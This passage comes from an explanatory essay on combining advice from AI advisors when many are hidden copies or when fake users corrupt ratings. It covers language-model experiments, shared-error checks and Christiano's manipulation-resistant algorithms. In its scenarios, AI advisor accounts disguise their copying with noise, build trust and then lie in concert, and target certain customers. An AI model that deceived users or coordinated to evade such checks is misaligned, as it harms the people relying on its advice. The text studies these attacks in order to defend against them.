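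Bara then proves that no rule that sees only the reports can always get this right. Suppose the shipment is equally likely to clear or not, and two advisors, each right 70 per cent of the time, both say it will clear. If the second simply copied the first, the chance that the shipment clears is 0.7. If they reached their answers independently, it is

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2} \approx 0.845.$$

The importer sees the same two reports in both cases, so it must give the same answer in both. That answer will be wrong by at least 0.072 in one of them, even though the importer knows exactly how accurate each advisor is.

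A weighted average always treats advisors that agree as copies. If they all forecast 0.7, the average is 0.7, whether there are two of them or 32. Agreement among copies therefore doesn't make Hedge's forecast overconfident. The copies do harm by outweighing other advisors, as in the takeover described earlier. The drawback is that the importer loses the extra confidence that independent agreement would have justified.

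The proof applies to a single pair of reports. Over many mornings, two independent advisors with 70 per cent accuracy would give the same yes-or-no answer 58 per cent of the time, while a plain copy would match the original every time. The chance that the independent pair would agree on 20 mornings in a row is about one in 54,000. The importer could therefore spot plain copying within a month, unless the accounts occasionally disagree.

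### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Bara tested these ideas in more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read short memos about the quarterly revenue of invented companies. Each memo gave one part of the revenue directly, another as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over an earlier figure, so the model had to work out the total. True revenues averaged about 500, with a typical spread of 100, and each memo had a random error, typically of 50.

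In the first experiment, the model read one memo about each of 300 companies up to 32 times, and a formula combined its answers into an estimate with a range that should contain the true revenue 95 per cent of the time. The naive version of the formula counts every answer as independent evidence. With one answer, its range contained the true revenue for 94.0 per cent of the companies. With 32 answers, the range was far too narrow and contained the true revenue for only 26.3 per cent. The actual error was about 5.5 times the error the formula predicted.

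A second version of the formula, which took into account that all the answers came from one memo, did much better. Its ranges contained the truth between 85 and 94 per cent of the time, however many answers it combined. It still fell short because it assumed that the model's own reading errors were independent, when in fact the model tended to misread a given memo in the same way each time. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the memo's error, $\nu^2$ that of the model's reading error and $\gamma$ the correlation between two readings, the average of $m$ readings has an error variance of

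$$\sigma^2 + \gamma\nu^2 + \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\nu^2}{m}.$$

Only the last term shrinks as the number of readings grows. On a separate set of 100 companies, Bara estimated $\gamma$ at 0.72. Repeated reading therefore helped very little, lowering the typical error from about 96 for a single answer to about 87 for the average of 32. When the formula included this correlation, the ranges contained the truth 94.0 to 95.3 per cent of the time. Bara labels this result exploratory because the decision to test the correction came after the simpler formula had failed.

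The second experiment kept the number of answers at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them. With a single memo, the naive formula's ranges contained the truth for 40.0 per cent of the companies. With 16 memos, each with its own random error, the figure was 92.7 per cent, the same as for the formula that was given the source of every answer. The naive formula therefore failed because the answers shared a source, not because there were many of them.

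The third experiment tested a program that looks for duplicates by comparing wording. Each test used four reports, drawn either from one memo or from four. Bara kept the estimates but replaced the explanation in each report with stock sentences, worded alike in half of the tests and differently in the other half. On average, the program found 1.425 more groups when the wording differed than when it was alike. It found only 0.040 more when the reports came from four memos rather than one, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. At every setting, the program either merged at least 84.6 per cent of the pairs that came from different memos but were worded alike, or split at least that share of the pairs that came from the same memo but were worded differently.

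The experiment largely guaranteed this contrast, because the stock sentences had no connection to the memo and the program therefore had no way to work out the source. Bara presents the experiment as a stress test and doesn't claim that every duplicate detector would fail this way. The setup does match what a competent attacker would do, since the haulage company can have a model rewrite every explanation from scratch. The study used only one small model, one kind of synthetic document and no actual attacker, so its percentages are weak evidence of how often real pools of advisors would mislead an importer.

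### What shared errors reveal

An importer that learns the outcomes can compare advisors by their mistakes, which are harder to disguise than their wording. If two advisors are each right 90 per cent of the time, each will make about ten mistakes over 100 mornings. They will be wrong together about once if their errors are independent, but all ten times if one is a copy of the other.

Kim and colleagues found that two models on one of their leaderboards, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the 14,042 questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

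Comparisons of wrong answers need a baseline, because some mistakes are easy to make. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates a separate baseline for each pair of models from how often all the other models give the same wrong answer to a question. Two advisors then look unusually alike if they share a rare mistake, but not if they share one that everyone makes. For yes-or-no forecasts, where there is only one way to be wrong, the importer can look for mornings when only the two advisors being compared were wrong.

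The baseline also has to allow for the errors that honest models share. With the error correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured, two unconnected advisors, each 90 per cent accurate, would be wrong together on four or five mornings in 100. Plain copies would be wrong together on ten, so they would still be easy to pick out.

The haulage company can hide its copies by adding noise. Suppose all its accounts use a single source that is right 90 per cent of the time, and each account independently reverses the source's answer on one morning in ten, chosen at random. The correlation between two accounts' errors then falls from 1 to 0.39, the same as for Kohli's judges, so the importer can no longer tell the accounts from ordinary models by this measure. But each account's accuracy also falls, from 90 to 82 per cent. If the ten honest advisors are right 90 per cent of the time and the learning rate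 is 0.074, the 990 disguised accounts lose their majority of the weight after about 775 mornings. If the company had not disguised them and the importer had not noticed, they would have kept nearly all the weight indefinitely.

The company can reword an explanation freely, but changing its pattern of errors makes it less accurate and so reduces its weight. This follows from what Bara calls the no-minting principle, that reports derived from one source cannot together contain more information than the source does. With one imperfect source, the company can't create hundreds of accounts that are all as accurate as the source and all wrong on different mornings.

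The check fails against a company that hides how much it knows. If the company always knows whether the shipment will clear, it can have each account give a wrong answer on a random tenth of the mornings. The accounts' records then look exactly like those of 990 independent advisors who are each right 90 per cent of the time, until the company has all the accounts lie about the vaccine cargo.

The test on 140 old shipments, suggested earlier to screen out guessers, would also reveal plain copies. An advisor with 90 per cent accuracy makes about 14 mistakes on it. A plain copy would repeat all of them, while an independent advisor would repeat only one or two. An unconnected model with the correlation given above would repeat about six. The importer could run this test before setting entry weights.

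### Records of origin and records of ownership

The importer could ask for a record of which documents, data feeds and models went into each report, and which other reports its maker had seen. The formula that did well in Bara's first two experiments was given this information. With such records, the importer could tell that two vendors had both relied on the port authority's bulletin, even if one wrote a paragraph and the other a table.

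The importer can't tell from the records alone how much to discount advisors that share a source. Two advisors that read the same bulletin may notice different things in it, so counting them as one would waste information. The importer still needs to estimate how strongly their errors are correlated, and Bara's first correction was too small because it underestimated that correlation. Advisors with separate sources can also make correlated errors, since two datasets can contain the same sampling error and two models can have learned the same wrong fact in training. An agent asked only to paraphrase a report may also add new information from its training.

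Vendors also have a reason to falsify the records. If the importer gives more weight to independent evidence, a vendor that admits to using the common bulletin loses weight to one that hides it, so self-reported records penalize honest vendors. Bara leaves open both this problem and the related problem of vendors that have good reason to keep their sources secret. Vendors could use cryptography to commit to their lists of sources in advance and then prove that the lists don't overlap without revealing them. Such a proof would not show that either list is complete.

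Verified ownership shows who could make several advisors lie on the same morning. Counting each company once, as with the identifiers described earlier, would cut the total harm from the haulage company's 990 copies from 62 points to 1.3, without discounting honest vendors for agreeing with one another. The company would gain nothing by rewording its explanations or adding noise.

*Hidden Clones* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that interpret images. It groups them by family, takes a vote within each family and then a vote among the families. It argues that this beats a plain vote when one family is much larger than the others, its members make similar mistakes, and each family is right more often than not. The method gains nothing if all families are the same size. It also requires knowing each model's family, and a vendor that resells another company's model may not disclose this.

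Nobody yet keeps reliable records of this kind for AI agents in general. Moltbook had a table of owners, but it listed whoever had signed up as the owner. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, lists identity standards for agents among the missing infrastructure that safety controls depend on. Some developers do without such records. In *Fortytwo*, Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025) describe their own network for pooling models' answers, which admits anyone that passes test questions and stakes its reputation. The network relies on the burden of meeting these requirements again for each extra account.

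An importer that buys under contract can recognise copies better than an open network can, because it can require each vendor to name its owner and the company whose model it uses. It could then set entry weights by owner and use records of origin and shared errors to judge how strongly agreement between different owners' advisors counts as evidence. Rival vendors that rely on the same model would keep separate entry weights, but the importer would know not to treat their agreement as confirmation.

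## What if fake users corrupt the feedback?

Verified owners and records of origin don't help if the scores behind the weights are false. So far the importer has scored its advisors itself, using outcomes it saw every evening. A service that recommends AI advisors to many customers often can't do this, because only the customer learns how the advice worked out. The service has to rely on customers' ratings, and an attacker can open customer accounts and submit false ones. These fake users give no advice and only change advisors' scores, unlike the fake raters in the section on the Influence Limiter, whose ratings were the advice.

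### Forty fake customers

Suppose a trade association runs a service with 100 customer accounts and two AI advisors that help importers word their customs declarations. Every morning each customer asks one question and later reports a loss between 0 and 1 for each advisor's answer. Sixty accounts belong to honest importers, who lose 0.1 on average with the good advisor and 0.6 with the bad one. A haulage company owns the bad advisor and the other 40 accounts, which always report a loss of 1 for the good advisor and 0 for the bad one.

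| | Good advisor | Bad advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by 60 honest importers | 6 | 36 |
| Reported by 40 fake users | 40 | 0 |
| Total per morning | 46 | 36 |

If the service pools the reports and runs Hedge on them at a learning rate of 0.074, the bad advisor has 98 per cent of the weight after five mornings. With corrupted feedback, its lead grows every day, whereas copied advisors that give bad advice lose weight with every error. Each honest importer loses about half a point more per morning than it would with the good advisor. Over a year of 250 mornings, the sixty honest importers together lose nearly 7,500 more points.

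With these two advisors, the company needs just over a third of the accounts, not 40 per cent. It needs fewer fake users when the advisors are closer in quality. If the bad advisor were only slightly worse than the good one, with an average loss of 0.2, just over 9 per cent would be enough.

### Counting only the honest users' losses

Hedge's guarantee holds in this example. Its total reported loss is guaranteed to be close to that of the advisor with the best reports, which here is the bad advisor. Christiano's doctoral dissertation, *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (2017), therefore changes what the guarantee measures.

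The dissertation's model has $N$ users and $M$ advisors. In each round, one user asks for advice, the service picks an advisor, and the user reports a loss for every advisor. An unknown set of users, $H$, reports honestly. The others know the algorithm and one another's plans, and can report anything. Regret is the total loss in the rounds that serve users in $H$, minus the loss of the single advisor that would have been best for those rounds. Other users' losses don't count, so a manipulator can't offset bad advice to an honest user by reporting low losses.

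The service doesn't have to identify the users in $H$, because the guarantee holds for every possible set of users at once. This also makes the guarantee useful when nobody is lying. If half of the importers trade in flowers and half in machine parts, and different advisors suit them, each half can count as its own $H$.

### Advisors that sleep

The fake reports would be harmless if the good advisor took no part in the rounds that serve fake users. Learning theorists model this by letting an advisor be "asleep" in some rounds, when its advice is not used. Like the latecomers that the importer admitted at its own record, a sleeping advisor is assigned the service's loss for the round, so its share of the weight stays the same. Hedge then does nearly as well as each advisor over the rounds when that advisor was awake. If the good advisor is awake exactly when an honest importer asks, Hedge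 does nearly as well as the good advisor over the honest importers' rounds, which is the guarantee they need.

Nobody knows which users are honest, but the service could cover every possibility by entering a copy of each advisor for each group of users, awake only for that group. One copy of the good advisor would then be awake for exactly the 60 honest importers. The designer would in effect be stuffing the pool on purpose, but this would add little regret because Hedge's usual bound depends on the number of copies only through its logarithm. A hundred users form $2^{100}$ groups, so two advisors need about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ copies, and the logarithm of that number is only about 70. Over the year's 25,000 decisions, the bound limits the honest importers' combined regret to about 935 points, compared with the 7,500 they lose when the service pools the reports.

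No computer can store that many weights. Some earlier work avoids storing them all by exploiting the way Hedge multiplies weights, but Christiano points out that this shortcut has to treat every user independently, so it can't use information about which users are connected.

### Learning when to be awake

Christiano's solution is to keep one copy of each advisor and let it learn whom to advise. *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) gives the simplest version.

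1. When a user asks for advice, the service looks up a number $z$ between 0 and 1 for each advisor, which measures how far that advisor is awake for that user.
2. It multiplies each advisor's weight by its $z$ and picks an advisor at random in proportion to the results.
3. The user reports a loss for every advisor. The service's own loss is the average of these, weighted by the chances in step 2.
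4. The service updates the main weights, charging each advisor $z$ times its own loss plus $1-z$ times the service's loss.
5. For each advisor, a small separate learner compares two options for this user. Being awake costs the advisor's loss, and being asleep costs the service's loss. It then moves $z$ toward the cheaper option.

Each advisor therefore tends to be awake for users whose reports raise its weight. The good advisor soon sleeps when one of the 40 fake users asks, because their reports only lower its weight. The bad advisor stays awake for the fake users and may gain a lot of weight from their praise. That weight does little harm, because the bad advisor learns from the honest importers' reports to sleep when those importers ask.

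The proof combines two facts about any advisor $x$. Write $\ell_t(x)$ for its reported loss in round $t$, $\hat\ell_t$ for the service's loss, $z_t$ for how far the advisor is awake, and $u_t$ for the user. Over $T$ rounds,

$$\sum_{t:\,u_t \in H} \bigl(\hat\ell_t - \ell_t(x)\bigr) \;\le\; \sum_{t} z_t\bigl(\hat\ell_t - \ell_t(x)\bigr) + O(\sqrt{TN}) \;\le\; O(\sqrt{T \ln M}) + O(\sqrt{TN}).$$

The left side is the honest users' regret to the advisor. The first step holds because the small learners choose when to wake the advisor nearly as well as if they had been given $H$. The second step is Hedge's ordinary guarantee that no advisor can do much better than the service while that advisor is awake. With two advisors and 100 users, the method needs 200 small learners instead of $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ copies.

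A fake user could exploit this simple version by making the good advisor look one point better than the service in one round and one point worse in the next. These reports cancel out, so they give the small learner no reason to put the advisor to sleep. But the algorithm multiplies the advisor's weight by $1+\eta$ and then by $1-\eta$, which leaves it slightly lower than before. With $\eta = 0.074$, a thousand such pairs cut the weight to about 0.4 per cent of its original value. Christiano's full algorithm adds a small penalty for volatile results while the advisor is awake, so the advisor learns to sleep in this case too. The honest users' losses then depend mainly on how many fake users there are, and much less on how often they report.

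### How much fake users can cost

The dissertation also improves the $\sqrt{TN}$ term, which charges the service for learning about every user. In one version every advisor starts fully awake for everyone, so only users who turn out to be outside $H$ add to the cost. If each user makes $k$ decisions and a fraction $\alpha$ of users are manipulators, the extra regret per user is then roughly

$$\sqrt{k\alpha}.$$

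In the association's case, $k$ is 250 and $\alpha$ is 0.4. Ignoring constants, the extra regret is $\sqrt{100}$, or 10 points per account over the year. This average is taken over all 100 accounts but counts only the honest importers' losses, so the total is 1,000 points, or about 17 for each of the 60 honest importers. With pooled reports, each of them loses nearly 125 points.

The regret per decision shrinks as $k$ grows, but the protection is weak at first. After each account has made four decisions, the bound is 1.3 points per account out of a possible 4, and each honest importer's share is about 2.1 points.

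Another version in the dissertation starts from a guess at the honest share and handles fake majorities better. The table applies this version's bound to a service with 1,000 advisors, again ignoring constants and assuming the guess is right.

| Fake users alongside 60 honest importers | Bound on regret per honest importer over 250 decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| 40 | 18 |
| 540 | 29 |
| 5,940 | 38 |
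| 599,940 | 51 |

An importer that relied only on its own experience would have a bound of about 42 by the same rough formula. Sharing reports is therefore worthwhile even if 99 per cent of the users are fake, though not if 99.99 per cent are. Replacing the 40 fake accounts every morning for a year would take 10,000 accounts in all and raise the bound only to about 39.

The added loss rises so slowly because it contains another logarithm. If one user in a hundred is honest, the users might form a hundred equal groups, each praising a different advisor. An honest importer must then learn from its own results which group shares its interests, which is like choosing among a hundred advisors. Christiano argues in *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* that no algorithm can avoid this loss when the groups are independent. The paper also gives an algorithm that learns the honest share instead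 of guessing it. Learning it adds a term to the loss that grows with the number of rounds, including the fake users' rounds, so the term can become large when fakes vastly outnumber honest users and report often.

### Using connections between users

A service that knows which users are connected can do better. Fake accounts can connect freely to one another, but they may struggle to connect to honest users. Let $\alpha_E$ be the fraction of all connections that link an honest user to a manipulator. Christiano's dissertation bounds the extra regret per user by about $\sqrt{k\alpha_E}$, plus a term that depends on how many connections each user has.

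Suppose the association grows to 10,000 accounts, of which 4,000 are fake. Each account lists 50 trading partners, and one link in a hundred joins an honest importer to a fake one. If we ignore the links, the bound is still $\sqrt{250 \times 0.4}$, or 10 points per account over the year. If we use them, the simple formula gives $\sqrt{250 \times 0.01}$, or 1.6. For a single decision the figures are 0.63 and 0.1, so the guarantee that uses the links seems useful from the first decision.

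The full theorem gives a weaker bound, replacing $\alpha_E$ with $\alpha_E + (\ln d)/d$, apart from constants, where $d$ is the number of connections each user has. With 50 connections, the added term is 0.078, nearly eight times $\alpha_E$, and the bounds become 4.7 for the year and 0.30 for one decision. Each importer would need about 650 connections to reduce the added term to 0.01. Some term of this kind is unavoidable, because a user's connections don't help if none of those partners ever uses the service. Christiano knows of no reason why it couldn't be as small as $1/d$, which would cut the yearly bound with 50 connections to 2.7.

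To use the connections, the algorithm keeps a table for each advisor that estimates how likely each pair of users is to belong to the same group. It favors tables that put connected users together, unless their reports give reason to separate them. Tracking a probability for every possible grouping would again take exponentially many numbers, so the algorithm instead allows any table that satisfies certain simpler conditions, a standard technique called semidefinite programming. Some of these tables don't correspond to any real set of probabilities, but the bound still holds.

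The guarantee depends on how hard it is to obtain a connection. A record of paid invoices between two importers is hard to fake at scale. But if the association counts any accepted contact request, and the importers let AI agents accept requests for them, the haulage company could easily raise $\alpha_E$.

### Deciding whether to deal with an advisor at all

Sometimes a user only has to decide whether to accept an offer from one advisor, rather than find the best of many. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) studies this problem. In each round, a user accepts or rejects an offer to deal with a resource, such as a merchant or an AI advisor. Accepting gives a payoff between −1 and 1. The proposed system works even when most users are malicious, when a resource's quality changes over time, and when no user meets the same resource twice.

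The standard of comparison also differs. The dissertation's guarantee for expert advice compares honest users with the best single advisor, whereas the reputation system compares them with a group that knew the best set of resources in advance and used only those. Because the reputation system only filters advisors, it can't tell a user which of a hundred acceptable ones is best. Users must also score mediocre advice as a loss if they could have got better advice elsewhere.

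The algorithm stores a probability that each user should interact with each resource. A learning algorithm repeatedly proposes changes that either link a group of users to a group of resources or cut the links between them. Once no such change would improve the results much, no honest group could have done much better by sticking to resources it chose itself.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014), the preprint of this work, bounds each user's regret over $k$ interactions at the order of $k^{2/3}$ and proves that no system can get below the order of $k^{1/2}$. At 250 interactions, these are about 40 and 16 points. The published paper describes the system as reaching optimal behavior after a constant number of interactions per user. That number doesn't grow with the size of the community, but it may still be large. By the $k^{2/3}$ formula, the regret per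 interaction falls to 0.1 only after 1,000 interactions each.

### When users see only the advice they took

In the expert-advice model, every user reports on every advisor, but real customers usually try one and never learn how the others would have done. Awerbuch and Kleinberg (2005) had already studied this harder case in *Competitive Collaborative Learning*. In their model, a constant fraction of users are honest, and the honest users form coalitions. At any given time, all members of a coalition would find the same average quality in a given resource. Their algorithm reduces the regret per honest user to any small constant in time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size.

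Christiano's results for this case are weaker, but they don't assume that honest users get the same average quality, and the dissertation proves that nothing much better is possible without such an assumption. In the proof, each user's first experience with an advisor is a coin toss, so other users' reports carry no information, and going back to an advisor doesn't help. There will be some advisor that at least half of the users haven't tried. A fair share of those users would have got good results from it, and the proof takes $H$ to be the ones who would have. With 1,000 advisors, every user could make 500 decisions, about two years' worth, while the users in $H$ keep losing a fixed fraction of a point per decision, even though that one advisor would have given them no losses.

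Awerbuch and Kleinberg's assumption may hold for a product with fixed quality, but an AI advisor can recognize its customers and treat them differently. The haulage company's advisor could serve most importers well and mislead only those that book many trucks. Honest reports from the other importers would then be true but would mislead the targeted ones. Christiano's guarantee still covers the targeted importers as their own $H$, but a small group has fewer reports to share, so it learns more slowly.

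The lower bound is less worrying if the advisors are choosing among a few actions. If a thousand advisors each recommend one of three ports, trying a port gives information about every advisor that recommended it. Christiano's bound for this case grows with the square root of the number of actions and only logarithmically with the number of advisors.

### Fake advisors behind fake users

These methods protect the service against false feedback, but they don't keep fake advisors out. In the association's case, raising the number of advisors from 1,000 to a million increases the bound per honest importer only from about 17.6 to 18.4 points, because the importers share the burden of finding a good advisor. Copies that hold most of the entry weight still control the advice on the first morning, even if every report is honest.

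Honest reports can shorten that takeover. One importer took about three months to get through the 62 rounds, but sixty honest importers who pool their reports get through them in two mornings. This gives the haulage company a good reason to attack the feedback too, because fake users who praise its copies could keep those copies in control permanently.

The guarantee limits the honest importers' combined loss, so some may lose much more than the average. It also treats all decisions alike, and fake users can report honestly for months before they lie about the vaccine cargo.

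Christiano suggests entry fees to deal with very large numbers of fake users, but leaves the details open. In the first example, 40 fake accounts could cause about 1,000 points of extra loss in a year, or 25 points each. A fee worth 25 points per account would cover the damage if the money went to the honest importers. The service doesn't know which accounts are theirs, so it would need a way to share out the fees without returning the haulage company's money to its fake accounts.
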